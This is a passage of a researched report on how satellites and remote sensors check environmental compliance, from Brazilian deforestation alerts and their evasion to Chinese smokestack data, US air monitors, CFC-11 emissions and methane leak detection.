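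These totals are much less certain than the finding that enforcement reduced clearing. The figure of 279,000 implies that clearing would otherwise have continued at about the 2004 rate for a decade, so it attributes almost none of the decline to lower farm prices or the other policies. The calculation also credits DETER with the entire increase in fines, although a government that had just made deforestation a priority would probably have issued more fines anyway. And it applies an effect measured from ordinary changes in cloud cover to a far larger change in enforcement.

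Mullan and colleagues estimate an even larger effect, with DETER preventing the clearing of 467,000 to 471,000 square kilometers by 2015. That is more than twice the area that PRODES recorded as cleared between 2001 and 2015. Their estimate includes indirect effects, such as a weaker link between commodity prices and clearing once farmers knew they were being monitored. But for the estimate to be right, clearing without DETER would have had to be well above the 2004 rate for years.

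Ferreira da Silva Filho separately estimated how alerts affected fines and how fines affected clearing, using squares 15 kilometers wide. In squares with new clearing between 2011 and 2020, the chance of at least one fine in a year was 13%. About 40% of those squares received an alert, which he estimated raised the chance of a fine by 7 percentage points. Averaged over all these squares, alerts therefore added about 3 points. He then used cloud cover and past fines to estimate that each additional point saved about 150 square kilometers of forest a year, or about 450 for all 3 points.

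| Estimate | Period | Clearing avoided per year, in square kilometers |
|---|---|---|
| Mullan and colleagues | 2005 to 2015 | about 42,000, if spread evenly |
| Assunção and colleagues | 2007 to 2016 | about 21,000 |
| Ferreira da Silva Filho | 2011 to 2020 | about 450 |

The largest estimate is more than 90 times the smallest, partly because they measure different things. Ferreira da Silva Filho counts only the fines that IBAMA would not have issued without an alert. He also studies a period when clearing was already low and DETER was missing most of it. In 2011, alerts covered about 10% of the area that PRODES later recorded as cleared, because clouds blocked the view and DETER missed small plots and gradual thinning. His method would also miss any general fear of satellites that had already discouraged people from clearing before 2011.

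He did find that inspections following an alert cost IBAMA less, about $1,700 each in operating expenses compared with $4,000 for the others, probably because teams spent less time searching for an offender.

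## 2008 to 2026: deforesters adapt, and Brazil's enforcement lapses and returns

By 2011 Brazil's rapid alert system, DETER, was missing most of the area cleared in the Amazon, partly because of clouds and partly because the large clearings its coarse sensor detected best had become much rarer. Researchers disagree about whether landowners had deliberately switched to clearings the satellites would miss or had just stopped making large ones. Annual clearing almost tripled between 2012 and 2021, although monitoring never stopped, and then fell to the lowest level on record in 2026.

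### Smaller clearings

*Pervasive Rise of Small-scale Deforestation in Amazonia* (Kalamandeen, Gloor and colleagues, 2018) used Global Forest Change, a University of Maryland map based on Landsat images. The map includes clearings smaller than 6.25 hectares, which PRODES, Brazil's yearly deforestation measurement, leaves out. Within the forest that PRODES monitors, these clearings made up about 23% of the loss in 2004 and 53% in 2013.

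That share would have risen even if the number of small clearings had stayed the same, because there were fewer large ones. Counts of clearings by size are more informative. They cover the whole Amazon, including Brazil's neighbors, and compare 2001 to 2007 with 2008 to 2014.

| Size of clearing | Change in number |
|---|---|
| under 1 hectare | +31% |
| 1 to 6.25 hectares | +3% |
| 6.25 to 50 hectares | −25% |
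| 50 to 100 hectares | −50% |
| 100 to 200 hectares | −57% |
| 200 to 500 hectares | −65% |
| 500 to 1,000 hectares | −70% |
| over 1,000 hectares | −73% |

The number of clearings between 1 and 6.25 hectares hardly changed, which suggests that not many landowners were shrinking their plots to fit under the 6.25-hectare PRODES limit. The growth was in plots under 1 hectare, and it was not statistically significant. A rancher who wanted 40 hectares of new pasture would have needed more than 40 plots of that size. Some landowners may still have evaded PRODES, since the number of clearings just below the limit held steady while every larger class shrank. Avoiding DETER was easier because its minimum was 25 hectares, but the class from 6.25 to 50 hectares is too broad to show whether people were keeping their clearings below that minimum.

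Kalamandeen and colleagues think evasion explains at most part of the shift to smaller clearings. Small farmers may have done more of the clearing as large ranchers cut back. Fire damage can also look like a small clearing on the Maryland map. Clearings became smaller in Bolivia too, where monitoring and penalties were weaker and landowners had less to evade.

### Two maps of the same forest

Richards, Arima and colleagues made a stronger case for evasion in *Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?* (2016). The government already used PRODES to measure deforestation, and in 2008 it began using it to restrict credit and identify offenders as well. If landowners responded by avoiding detection, PRODES should have agreed with an independent map before 2008 and diverged from it afterward.

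From 2002 to 2008, PRODES recorded an average loss of about 19,000 square kilometers a year and Global Forest Change about 20,000. From 2009 to 2013, the PRODES average fell to about 5,000 and the Global Forest Change average to about 10,000. Richards and colleagues estimated that PRODES had missed nearly 9,000 square kilometers of clearing because landowners had shifted their clearing to places it did not monitor. These included small plots, dry forest, and secondary forest, which has regrown on land cleared earlier.

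The gap was widest in northern Mato Grosso and northeastern Pará. Many commercial farmers there had hired mapping specialists to register their land, so they probably knew what PRODES left out. Leah VanWey, one of the researchers, said "landowners are working around it" (Brown University, 2016).

But much of the gap would have opened even if nobody had changed their behavior. Global Forest Change identified only about 73% of the loss that PRODES recorded. If clearing outside the scope of PRODES stayed constant, Global Forest Change should have shown a fall of only about 10,200 square kilometers a year when the PRODES total fell by 14,000. The gap would then have widened by about 3,800 square kilometers a year, close to the actual figure of about 4,000. Richards and colleagues report that clearing in dry and riverside forest was steady. Enforcement may have neither reduced nor increased this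 kind of clearing.

Some of the forest loss that PRODES appeared to miss may have been burned forest that was still standing. Global Forest Change recorded unusually high losses in 2010 and 2012, when satellites also detected unusually many fires.

INPE, which runs PRODES, rejected the study. Its monitoring specialist Dalton Valeriano accepted that the pattern of clearing had changed but denied that small clearings were going unnoticed. He told Esteves (2016) that INPE had been monitoring clearings under 6 hectares since 2011 and passing the data to enforcement agencies. Rajão, Moutinho and Soares (2017), in *The Rights and Wrongs of Brazil's Forest Monitoring Systems*, listed other official systems the study had ignored, including one for selective logging and one for secondary forest. Bustamante, Valeriano and colleagues (2017) replied formally in *Are Brazil deforesters avoiding detection?*,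 calling the analysis biased and "not very robust".

These other systems answer only part of the criticism. Inspectors could learn about a five-hectare clearing from them, but the government still used PRODES to decide which municipalities to put on its priority list. *Enforcement Evasion Highlights Need for Better Satellite‐Based Forest Governance* (Richards, Cohn and colleagues, 2017) maintained that PRODES was capturing a declining share of deforestation because enforcement focused on the forest it covered. Carlos Souza of Imazon, a Brazilian research institute independent of the government, told Esteves that a shift to secondary forest was plausible, but that the study gave an incomplete account of Brazil's monitoring.

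Richards and colleagues recommended separating monitoring from enforcement, because people have a reason to distort any measurement used to punish them. Complete separation would have deprived Brazil's inspectors and banks of their best map. Analysts can get some of the same protection by comparing the enforcement map with one that isn't used to impose penalties, provided they know how the two differ. A compute threshold for AI would create a similar incentive to stay just below the limit or to split a facility into smaller ones.

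Better sensors have since made small clearings harder to hide. According to *Brazilian Amazon indigenous territories under deforestation pressure*, DETER used images with 250-meter pixels until 2015 and now uses images with 64-meter and 56-meter pixels. A 64-meter pixel covers about 0.4 hectares, compared with 6.25 hectares for a 250-meter pixel.

### Violations that images alone cannot prove

An accurate map of cleared land does not show where a cow has been. A calf may be born on one ranch, raised on another and fattened on a third before slaughter. The meatpackers that joined the 2009 cattle pledge mostly checked the last ranch. A rancher with an illegal clearing could therefore sell cattle to a neighbor with a clean record, who then sold them to the slaughterhouse, a practice known as cattle laundering.

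Animal health agencies issue a permit each time cattle move between ranches, so a chain of permits can connect a slaughterhouse to an illegal pasture. But Nunes, Soares-Filho and colleagues write in *Lessons from the historical dynamics of environmental law enforcement* (2024) that most deforesters can still get these permits, as well as loans. They recommend public databases that cover indirect suppliers, such as the SeloVerde platform in the state of Pará.

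Brazil's rural environmental registry (CAR) lets inspectors match a clearing to a name, but owners submit the property boundaries themselves. Registration is a condition for rural credit, and land grabbers can also use it to support a false claim. Nunes and colleagues found 11,300 entries, covering 2.9 million hectares in total, that each overlapped protected areas or indigenous lands by more than 25%. An inspector can locate a clearing precisely from such an entry but can't rely on it to show who controls the land.

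Damage from fire and logging, which PRODES leaves out, is also hard to attribute. An image can show how far a fire spread, but usually not whether somebody lit it to clear forest or lost control of a fire on existing pasture. It can also show logging roads, but not whether the trees removed were the ones a permit allowed.

Deforestation may also move to places with looser rules. In most of the Cerrado, the savanna to the south and east, landowners must preserve only 20% of their property, compared with 80% in the Amazon, so a clearing that would almost certainly be illegal in the Amazon may be lawful there. Proving a violation requires the property's boundaries, its permits and a record of what its owner has already cleared.

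The annual figures give mixed evidence that stricter rules in the Amazon pushed clearing into the Cerrado. In 2023, clearing fell by about a fifth in the Amazon but rose slightly in the Cerrado, to about 11,000 square kilometers, which is consistent with displacement. But clearing was rising in both regions in 2021 and reached record lows in both in 2026, which suggests that causes shared by both regions, such as farm prices and national politics, mattered more in those years. Some clearing may also have moved to Bolivia, where Kalamandeen and colleagues found that a cluster of intense forest loss grew from about 300 square kilometers in 2001–2007 to about 9,560 in 2008–2014. They suggest that soy farmers leaving Brazil may have contributed, but did not test this.

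### Why fines had so little effect

IBAMA issued 84,300 fines for destroying vegetation in the Amazon between 2004 and 2018, according to Nunes and colleagues. Offenders paid about 1,070 fines a year, and only 17% of cases ended in payment.

Of the 43,900 properties in the land registry with potentially illegal clearing between 2009 and 2018, only 10% faced any sanction. IBAMA's notices covered a larger share of the potentially illegal clearing by area, 45% in 2015 and 33% in 2018, because the agency concentrated on large clearings.

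These figures give a rough estimate of the fine an offender could expect to pay. The usual fine for illegally clearing 40 hectares was 40,000 euros. With a 10% chance of being sanctioned and a 17% chance of then having to pay, a rancher's expected cost was 680 euros, or 17 euros per hectare. At the 45% sanction rate for large clearings, it was about 3,060 euros, or 77 per hectare. Both estimates assume that offenders were as likely to pay large fines as small ones. Detection deters few people if little happens afterward, as Iklé pointed out about arms control.

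Fines were collected slowly because each one begins an administrative case. An official has to judge the case, the offender can appeal, and a higher authority then decides the appeal before the government can collect. In 2021 IBAMA had nearly 99,000 undecided cases, 27 officials to judge them in the first instance and one authority to hear appeals. At two cases each per working day, the 27 officials would have needed more than seven years to clear the backlog. A case can expire after five years without administrative action, so delay could save an offender from paying.

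Congress canceled many penalties in 2012, when it revised the Forest Code to grant an amnesty for 58% of the illegal deforestation before 2008. Nunes and colleagues estimate that the law suspended 11,400 fines worth $1.07 billion. The amnesty rewarded landowners who had delayed payment and gave others reason to hope for another one. Clearing began to rise in 2013, but it rose slowly at first, so it is hard to say how much the law contributed.

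An embargo has a more immediate effect because it applies to the land. IBAMA publishes the location, so banks can refuse loans and meatpackers can refuse cattle without waiting for a judgment against a particular person. The owner can't escape the embargo by putting off payment. Credit restrictions work similarly.

According to Nunes and colleagues, landowners burdened by sanctions such as embargoes on productive land were among those who pushed for the new Forest Code of 2012, which is some indirect evidence that these measures hurt. But an embargo still depends on buyers and lenders checking for it. Ranchers can graze cattle on embargoed pasture and sell them through a neighbor, and deforesters often got loans despite the rules.

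### Alerts continue while enforcement falls

President Jair Bolsonaro, who took office in January 2019, had long complained about what he called an "industry of fines". INPE's alerts for June 2019 covered about 88% more land than a year earlier. In July he accused the institute of publishing false data. Its director, Ricardo Galvão, publicly defended the figures, and the government dismissed him in early August. INPE kept publishing alerts, and PRODES data later confirmed that clearing had risen by about a third in the year to July 2019.

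The annual PRODES figures show deforestation before and after. The 2025 figure is INPE's first estimate, as reported in *Desmatamento na Amazônia cai ao menor nível em 11 anos* (Porto, 2026). The 2026 figure is also preliminary.

| Year to July | Square kilometers cleared | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 4,571 | Forest Code amnesty |
| 2018 | 7,536 | |
| 2019 | 10,129 | Bolsonaro takes office |
| 2020 | 10,851 | army leads field operations |
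| 2021 | 13,038 | |
| 2022 | 11,594 | |
| 2023 | 9,064 | new government restores the action plan |
| 2024 | 6,518 | |
| 2025 | 5,796 | |
| 2026 | 3,335 | soy traders leave the moratorium |

Enforcement fell sharply while the monitoring stayed in place. IBAMA issued about 4,600 notices a year for destroying vegetation in the Amazon from 2012 to 2018, but only 2,600 a year in 2019 and 2020. Embargoes fell by 59%, and seizures and destruction of equipment by 55%. The agency's number of field inspectors had also been falling, from 1,311 in 2010 to 691 in 2020.

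The government put the armed forces in charge of field operations. Average yearly spending on enforcement rose from $21.1 million to $67.4 million, but the military operations led to few penalties. The average cost of a notice rose from $3,800 before 2019 to $15,700 in 2019 and $42,100 in 2020. Alerts increased by 113% during the first army-led operation and by 60% during the second.

Offenders who were fined also became less likely to pay. In 2019 the government added conciliation hearings before judgment and centralized the decisions. Two years later officials had completed about 250 hearings, fewer than 2% of the notices issued in that time. The share of cases ending in payment fell from 17% to 5%. For the rancher with 40 hectares, this drop would have cut the expected cost from 680 euros to 200, even if the chance of being fined had stayed the same.

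INPE kept publishing accurate data throughout these years, so they are the closest Brazil has come to an experiment in monitoring without enforcement. Alerts alone did not keep clearing low. The effect of enforcement is harder to measure from this period, because clearing had been rising since 2013 and other conditions changed too. The president's support for miners and land claimants encouraged people to expect leniency, and a weak currency raised what farmers earned from exporting beef and soy.

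The drop in notices could explain about a third of the increase in clearing, based on an earlier estimate of the effect of fines. Average clearing in 2019 and 2020 was 62% higher than in the previous decade, an increase of about 4,000 square kilometers a year. Two thousand fewer notices is an average of almost four fewer in each of the 521 municipalities in Assunção and colleagues' cloud-cover study. At their estimate of 5% per fine, that would raise clearing by roughly 20%.

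Nunes and colleagues cite a different estimate, that each fine prevented about 4 hectares of clearing in Mato Grosso and 10 in Pará. At those rates, 2,000 fewer fines would add only 80 to 200 square kilometers of clearing. Both calculations leave out the loss of embargoes and seizures and the effect of a president who had openly attacked the inspectors, but they make it unlikely that the drop in fines alone was the main cause of the increase in clearing.

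The government also decided when to publish bad news. INPE's report on the 2021 deforestation total, the highest since 2006, was dated 27 October, but the government released it on 18 November, after that year's UN climate summit in Glasgow had ended. The delay could not hide the trend, because INPE's regular alerts and independent maps had already shown that clearing was high.

### Field inspections return and embargoes go remote

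Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to the presidency in January 2023 and restored his first government's action plan against deforestation. IBAMA's notices and sanctions in the region were more than double the average for the same period in the previous four years, and alerts fell by 43% from 2022, according to Nunes and colleagues.

IBAMA also imposed many more embargoes remotely. An analyst compares the outline of a new clearing with property boundaries and permits. If nobody had permission to clear the land, IBAMA can embargo it and notify the registered owner without sending a team. The method depends on accurate coordinates. Only 5% of notices included any coordinates in 2004, when the action plan began, compared with 61% in 2011.

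Remote embargoes can reach many more offenders than field inspections. Field operations cost an average of $11,100 per embargo between 2004 and 2018, and a team can visit only a few places in a day. But an analyst working remotely cannot seize a bulldozer or catch someone using it. Where people clear public land without registering a claim, enforcers may have nobody to notify, and a false registration can point them to the wrong owner. *Post-Crackdown Effectiveness of Field-Based Forest Law Enforcement in the Brazilian Amazon* found that inspections in 2009 and 2010 discouraged clearing nearby. An emailed notice might not deter neighbors in the same way.

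In October 2026, INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026) estimated clearing in the year to July at 3,335 square kilometers. Ritchie's *Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon falls to its lowest year on record* (2026) notes that this was the lowest total since measurements began in 1988. It was 27% below the previous low, in 2012. The figure is preliminary, but the record looks secure. If INPE raised the figure by 8%, as it did with its 2008 estimate, the total would be only about 3,600 square kilometers.

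DETER alerts had already shown a decline. They covered 2,874 square kilometers in the same twelve months, down from 4,495 a year earlier (Brandão 2026, *Desmatamento na Amazônia cai 36,87% no último ano*). That was the lowest total since the current series began in 2016. It equals 86% of the PRODES estimate, which suggests that DETER misses much less than it did in 2011. The comparison is rough because the two systems do not always map the same clearings.

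The Cerrado lost 5,517 square kilometers over the year, about 65% more than the Amazon. This was also a record low in a series that began in 2013, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Amazônia e cerrado têm menor desmatamento já registrado* (2026). INPE's *Brasil alcança menores taxas de desmatamento da série histórica* reports that deforestation fell 23.8% in the Cerrado and 41.8% in the Amazon, so at least in 2026, less clearing in the Amazon did not come with more in the Cerrado.

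The Amazon total excludes the fires reported since September because the measurement year ended in July, as EconoTimes' *Brazil Estimates Amazon Deforestation Fell 41.8% to a Record Low* (2026) points out. Even within the measurement year, many of those fires would have counted only if they had destroyed nearly all the trees.

Clearing fell as enforcement returned, but the timing does not prove that enforcement was the cause, since clearing had already fallen by 11% in the year to July 2022, before the change of government. Researchers would need a study like the one based on cloud cover to separate the effect of inspections and embargoes from that of prices and political expectations. Even so, clearing was 71% lower in 2026 than in 2022, so the government was still able to regain control after the losses of the Bolsonaro years.

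### The soy pledge ends as European rules begin

Private enforcement, by contrast, weakened. The main soy traders withdrew from the Soy Moratorium in January 2026, after leading soy-producing states passed laws removing tax benefits from companies that took part. The satellite checks still worked, but the state laws had made acting on them expensive.

On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court upheld those laws but also ruled that the soy moratorium was constitutional (Sá Pessoa 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*). It reasoned that companies are free to make such agreements, but that states are not obliged to give tax benefits to companies that do (Macia 2026, *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições*). The court also ended the pending cases over the moratorium, including those at the competition authority (O Tempo 2026, *STF extingue todos os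 processos sobre Moratória da Soja*). The ruling removed much of the legal uncertainty but did not restore the incentive to take part. The traders' industry association welcomed it but referred to the moratorium in the past tense.

The dispute was partly about land clearing that Brazilian law permits. Under the moratorium, a farmer who legally cleared 20% of a property could still lose access to the main buyers. Farmers' groups objected to private companies imposing a stricter rule than Congress had.

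A study published in *Science* in July 2026, which Sá Pessoa describes, found that the moratorium had reduced deforestation in areas at risk by 35% in its first decade. Earlier research found a small effect or none, perhaps partly because the studies measured different things. A reduction that is large where soy is likely to expand can be small relative to all clearing in the Amazon. The new study estimates that ending the moratorium could lead to as much as 14,000 square kilometers of additional deforestation over ten years. Spread evenly, that would be 1,400 square kilometers a year, or 42% of the 2026 total. The record low does not contradict this forecast, because the period it covers includes only about six months after the traders left.

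The European Union's deforestation regulation could replace some of that pressure. It covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, and many products made from them. Companies must show that the goods did not come from land deforested after 31 December 2020, even if the clearing was legal, and supply the coordinates of the land that produced them. For cattle, that includes every place where the animals were kept, which addresses the weakness that cattle laundering exploits.

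The rules were due to apply from the end of 2024, but the EU postponed them twice. They now take effect for large and medium-sized companies on 30 December 2026. The European Commission adopted measures in July on which products the rules cover (EUbusiness, *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation*, 2026). Condon (2026), in *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone*, reported in September that a briefing for Australian exporters had removed any doubt that the rules would go ahead.

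Enforcement of the EU's deforestation law is still untested. Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) warned at the end of October that large palm oil companies risked violating the rules. Coordinates will make it easy to check a Brazilian soy field against satellite maps, but a dishonest supplier could give the coordinates of a different field. Exporters could comply by sending Europe the soy from older farmland and selling the rest elsewhere, for example to China, which is already the largest buyer of Brazilian soy.

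## 2014 to 2026: distant sensors check emissions reports

Brazil's government measures forest clearing itself, but emissions rules usually leave the measuring to the polluter or a local agency, either of which may have a reason to report a low figure. Satellites and distant ground stations can supply a second figure that the reporting party cannot alter.

### Smokestack readings in China

In July 2014 China lowered its sulfur dioxide limit for existing coal power plants from 400 milligrams per cubic meter of exhaust to 200 in most of the country. The limit fell to 50 in "key regions", the crowded and heavily polluted areas around Beijing and the Yangtze and Pearl River deltas. Instruments in the smokestacks recorded the concentration every hour, and the plants had to upload the readings to public websites.

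*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) collected these readings for 256 plants and compared some of them with measurements from a NASA satellite. The satellite's pixels are too coarse to separate a plant from its neighbors, so the researchers averaged the satellite readings within 35 kilometers of each plant. They kept only the 35 plants that had at least half of the power plant capacity in that circle. In each dataset, they estimated how much sulfur dioxide changed at the deadline, controlling for the season, the weather and differences between plants.

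Outside the key regions, the plants reported a fall of 32.5% and the satellite data showed one of 20.8%. A smaller fall is plausible because the satellite also picks up sulfur dioxide from other sources. In the key regions, the plants reported a fall of 51%, but the satellite data showed none. (These percentages are logarithmic changes. The 51% corresponds to an ordinary fall of about 40%.)

Plant managers may have falsified readings or left out bad ones. Penalties for falsifying data had been lower than those for exceeding the limit. Compliance at key-region plants had improved sharply when they resumed reporting after gaps in their data, which lasted 19 days on average. But the plants could also have shifted work to dirtier units that had no monitors. Only about half of the hourly readings in the key regions met the new limit after the deadline, so many plants were reporting their own violations.

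The key-region result also comes from a small sample of 190 monthly observations, roughly seven plants' worth. The 95% range for the reported fall runs from almost nothing to far more than 51%. Karplus and colleagues call manipulation plausible. Their evidence would justify sending inspectors to the key regions, but not fining any particular plant.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses ground monitors to judge whether counties meet national limits on fine particles in the air. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money. Between 2001 and 2013, 42% of the monitors ran only one day in six, which cost about half as much as running them daily. The EPA published the monitoring schedule in advance.

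Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to estimate particle pollution on the other five days. Pollution near these monitors was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had been good.

The monitoring schedule probably caused the gap, because weather and business do not follow a six-day cycle. The gap disappeared after a monitor was retired, and sites with daily monitoring had none. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. On days when the monitors were running, those in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking residents to cut pollution.

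The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), which covered 2014 to 2020, found a similar problem, though not in all the same places. Pollution was about 9% higher on off-days at monitors that ran one day in three, but results for monitors that ran one day in six were inconclusive. Pollution was also about 4% higher when daily monitors were offline. Those monitors have no scheduled days off, so the schedule cannot explain that gap. Equipment may fail more often in dirty air, or agencies may switch monitors off when they expect a bad day.

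*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) proposed testing for deliberate shutdowns by checking whether monitors stop on days when the local government has forecast bad air. The EPA's preliminary analysis found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle monitors were offline disproportionately often on high-pollution days. The inspector general stressed that these findings do not prove malicious behavior at any one site.

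The EPA agreed to share the monitoring schedule only with monitoring agencies and their laboratories, and to check monitors regularly against other measurements. Keeping a schedule secret takes little effort, but the change came four years after Zou's study appeared.

### CFC-11: a banned gas returns

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, required countries to stop producing the gas CFC-11 by 2010. Manufacturers had used it mainly to make insulating foam, which leaks the gas for decades, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly.

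Scientists track CFC-11 by sampling air at remote stations such as Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The gas lasts about 57.5 years in the atmosphere on average, so without any emissions its concentration would fall by about 1.7% a year. From 2002 to 2012 it fell by 0.85% a year, so emissions were replacing about half of what the atmosphere destroyed. By 2015 to 2017 it was falling by only 0.4% a year, which means emissions were replacing about three quarters.

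*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, after 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Changes in atmospheric circulation might have accounted for up to half of the apparent increase, but two other signs pointed to new emissions. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by half, and at Mauna Loa, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall together with other industrial gases in air from eastern Asia.

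Data from the remote stations could suggest which region the emissions came from, but not which factory. A month later, UN Environment (2018) reported that investigations by the *New York Times* and a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, pointed to eight factories in China. The campaigners later found that 18 of the 22 companies they interviewed in ten provinces were using CFC-11 to make foam, according to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*. Chinese inspectors seized 30 tonnes in two raids that August. But when they checked 1,172 companies, they found the gas at only 10. The campaigners argued that unregistered businesses were producing it out of the authorities' sight.

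Two stations closer to China, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, narrowed the location. They detect individual plumes of pollution from the mainland, which researchers traced to their sources using weather models. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) reported the result. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, written by scientists who did the work, puts the increase at about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces. This explained at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest, because much of the world is too far from any station.

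Emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, in a single year, according to *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021). The drop came before the pandemic slowed the economy and returned emissions to roughly their pre-2013 level. The researchers think stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused it.

Recorded enforcement was surprisingly limited for such a large effect. China Daily reports official figures of 14 cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018, with 84 tonnes seized. Cooling Post quotes a campaigner complaining that China had found only three small production sites, while the treaty's experts estimated illegal production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. Publicity and the threat of raids may have persuaded many producers to stop before anyone caught them.

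There may also have been less secret production than the experts thought. Liu, Duan and colleagues estimate in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise and sets back progress* (2025) that old products alone could have released 43,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2014 to 2018, and possibly as much as 56,000. Atmospheric measurements put total emissions at about 69,000. But old foam leaks gradually, so it is unlikely to explain a 26% fall in one year. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, also rose above expectations in eastern China and fell shortly before CFC-11 emissions did. Some illegal production almost certainly took place, though its scale is uncertain.

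Ground stations rather than satellites did most of this monitoring, and they had to detect a change of about one part per trillion a year. CFC-11 was a favorable case because it has no natural sources and stays in the air long enough to reach every station. Even so, about five years passed between the start of the rise in emissions and the publication of the finding.

Montzka told CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, that the treaty appeared to have passed "a major test". It has worked less well for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that an amendment to the treaty restricts. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* describes a study that traced 40% of emissions to eastern China. According to a summary of the treaty's *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025), the gap between measured and reported emissions was 11,400 to 12,800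 tonnes in 2023, about the same as the year before.

### From a spectrum to a leak rate

Satellites are more useful for methane, which often escapes from oil and gas equipment in concentrated plumes. Software calculates the amount of methane in each pixel from the sunlight missing at the wavelengths the gas absorbs, near 1.65 and 2.3 micrometers. Analysts subtract the normal background and look for a patch of excess methane stretching downwind from a possible source. They then estimate how fast the wind is carrying the gas away:

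leak rate = mass of excess methane × wind speed ÷ length of the plume.

Suppose a plume 2 kilometers long contains 500 kilograms of excess methane and the wind speed is 3 meters a second. The leak rate is then 0.75 kilograms a second, or 2,700 kilograms an hour. If the wind speed is actually 4 meters a second, the leak rate is 3,600 kilograms an hour. Few wells have a wind gauge nearby, so analysts usually take the wind speed from a weather model, and this estimate is often the largest source of error.

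In 2021 engineers in the Arizona desert released metered amounts of methane while satellites passed overhead. Five teams that did not know the amounts analyzed the images. They correctly identified 71% of the releases, and three quarters of their estimates were within 50% of the true rate.

The trade-off between coverage and detail applies to leaks too, so instruments that cover large areas miss all but the biggest.

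| Type of instrument | Coverage | Pixel width | Smallest leak it typically finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-area (TROPOMI) | nearly the whole globe daily | about 5.5 to 7 km | roughly 8,000 to 25,000 kg an hour |
| General land mapping (Sentinel-2, Landsat) | all land every few days | 20 to 30 m | roughly 1,000 to 3,000 kg an hour over bright, even ground |
| Aimed at single sites (GHGSat, Tanager-1) | chosen scenes, mostly 10 to 20 km wide | 25 to 30 m | roughly 100 kg an hour |

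Operators can use a wide-area instrument to find a suspicious region and a sharper one to find the source. But a field with a thousand leaks of 20 kilograms an hour each emits 20 tonnes an hour, and even the sharpest instruments would not reliably detect any single leak.

Satellites can also miss short leaks. A satellite that observes a well once a week has a 3% chance of passing overhead during a leak that lasts five hours. If clouds hide the well half the time, the chance of seeing the leak falls to 1.5%. If the well leaked for five hours every week, at random times, the chance of catching it at least once in a year would be about 54%. An operator who released gas only at night would escape detection by these instruments, because they need sunlight.

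One image is also weak evidence of a year's emissions. A leak of 2,700 kilograms an hour releases 13.5 tonnes if it lasts five hours but nearly 24,000 tonnes if it continues all year. Satellites can distinguish these cases only through repeated observations.

### Thousands of alerts, few answers

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched the Methane Alert and Response System in 2022 to notify governments and companies of very large leaks. The system uses data from more than 30 satellite instruments, according to New Energy World. By October 2025 UNEP had sent over 3,500 alerts about events in 33 countries, OGN News reported. The share that received a response had risen from 1% to 12% in a year.

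UNEP had documented 25 cases in which somebody acted to reduce the emissions, about one for every 140 alerts. The true rate of repair is probably higher, since several alerts can concern the same leak and some operators may fix leaks without telling anyone. Still, a response to an alert clearly does not always mean a repair. The International Energy Agency's 2026 report on the alerts again put the response rate at around 12%, so the rapid improvement does not seem to have continued.

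Detection does not limit the system. Altiorem's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026), which summarizes another report by the energy agency, says satellites detected over 5 million tonnes of methane from large events in 2025.

Some governments may lack the staff to identify the operator and investigate. Particle News' *UN says responses to methane alerts rise to 12%* reports response rates close to 100% in Yemen, Argentina and Oman, and credits UNEP's training of about 2,000 engineers, officials and others across some 40 countries. But lack of expertise can't explain the 2% response rate that Earthworks' *Big Oil's Big Methane Is Still a Big Problem* reports for the United States. The campaign group counts 1,300 large events there since 2022, about a tenth of the world total. Countries with only a few operators to contact may reach a high rate more easily, so the comparison is not entirely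 fair.

The simplest explanation is that recipients lose little by ignoring an alert. UNEP has no power to inspect a well or fine its owner, whereas Brazil's deforestation alerts go to an agency that can fine offenders and seize their equipment. Repairs can pay for themselves when the operator can sell the gas it saves. The operator has less reason to act if no pipeline can take the gas, or if it owns the pipeline but not the gas inside. Some leaks will also have stopped before the alert arrives.

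### A lost satellite and uneven rules

MethaneSAT, which the Environmental Defense Fund launched in March 2024, was meant to fill the gap between wide-area instruments and those aimed at single sites. It observed strips about 200 kilometers wide and was sensitive enough to estimate an oil field's total methane emissions, including those from many small leaks. The satellite cost about $88 million and worked for little more than a year. Its controllers lost contact on 20 June 2025 and later found that it had lost power. Other satellites still detected large plumes, but none could directly replace MethaneSAT for measuring whole fields.

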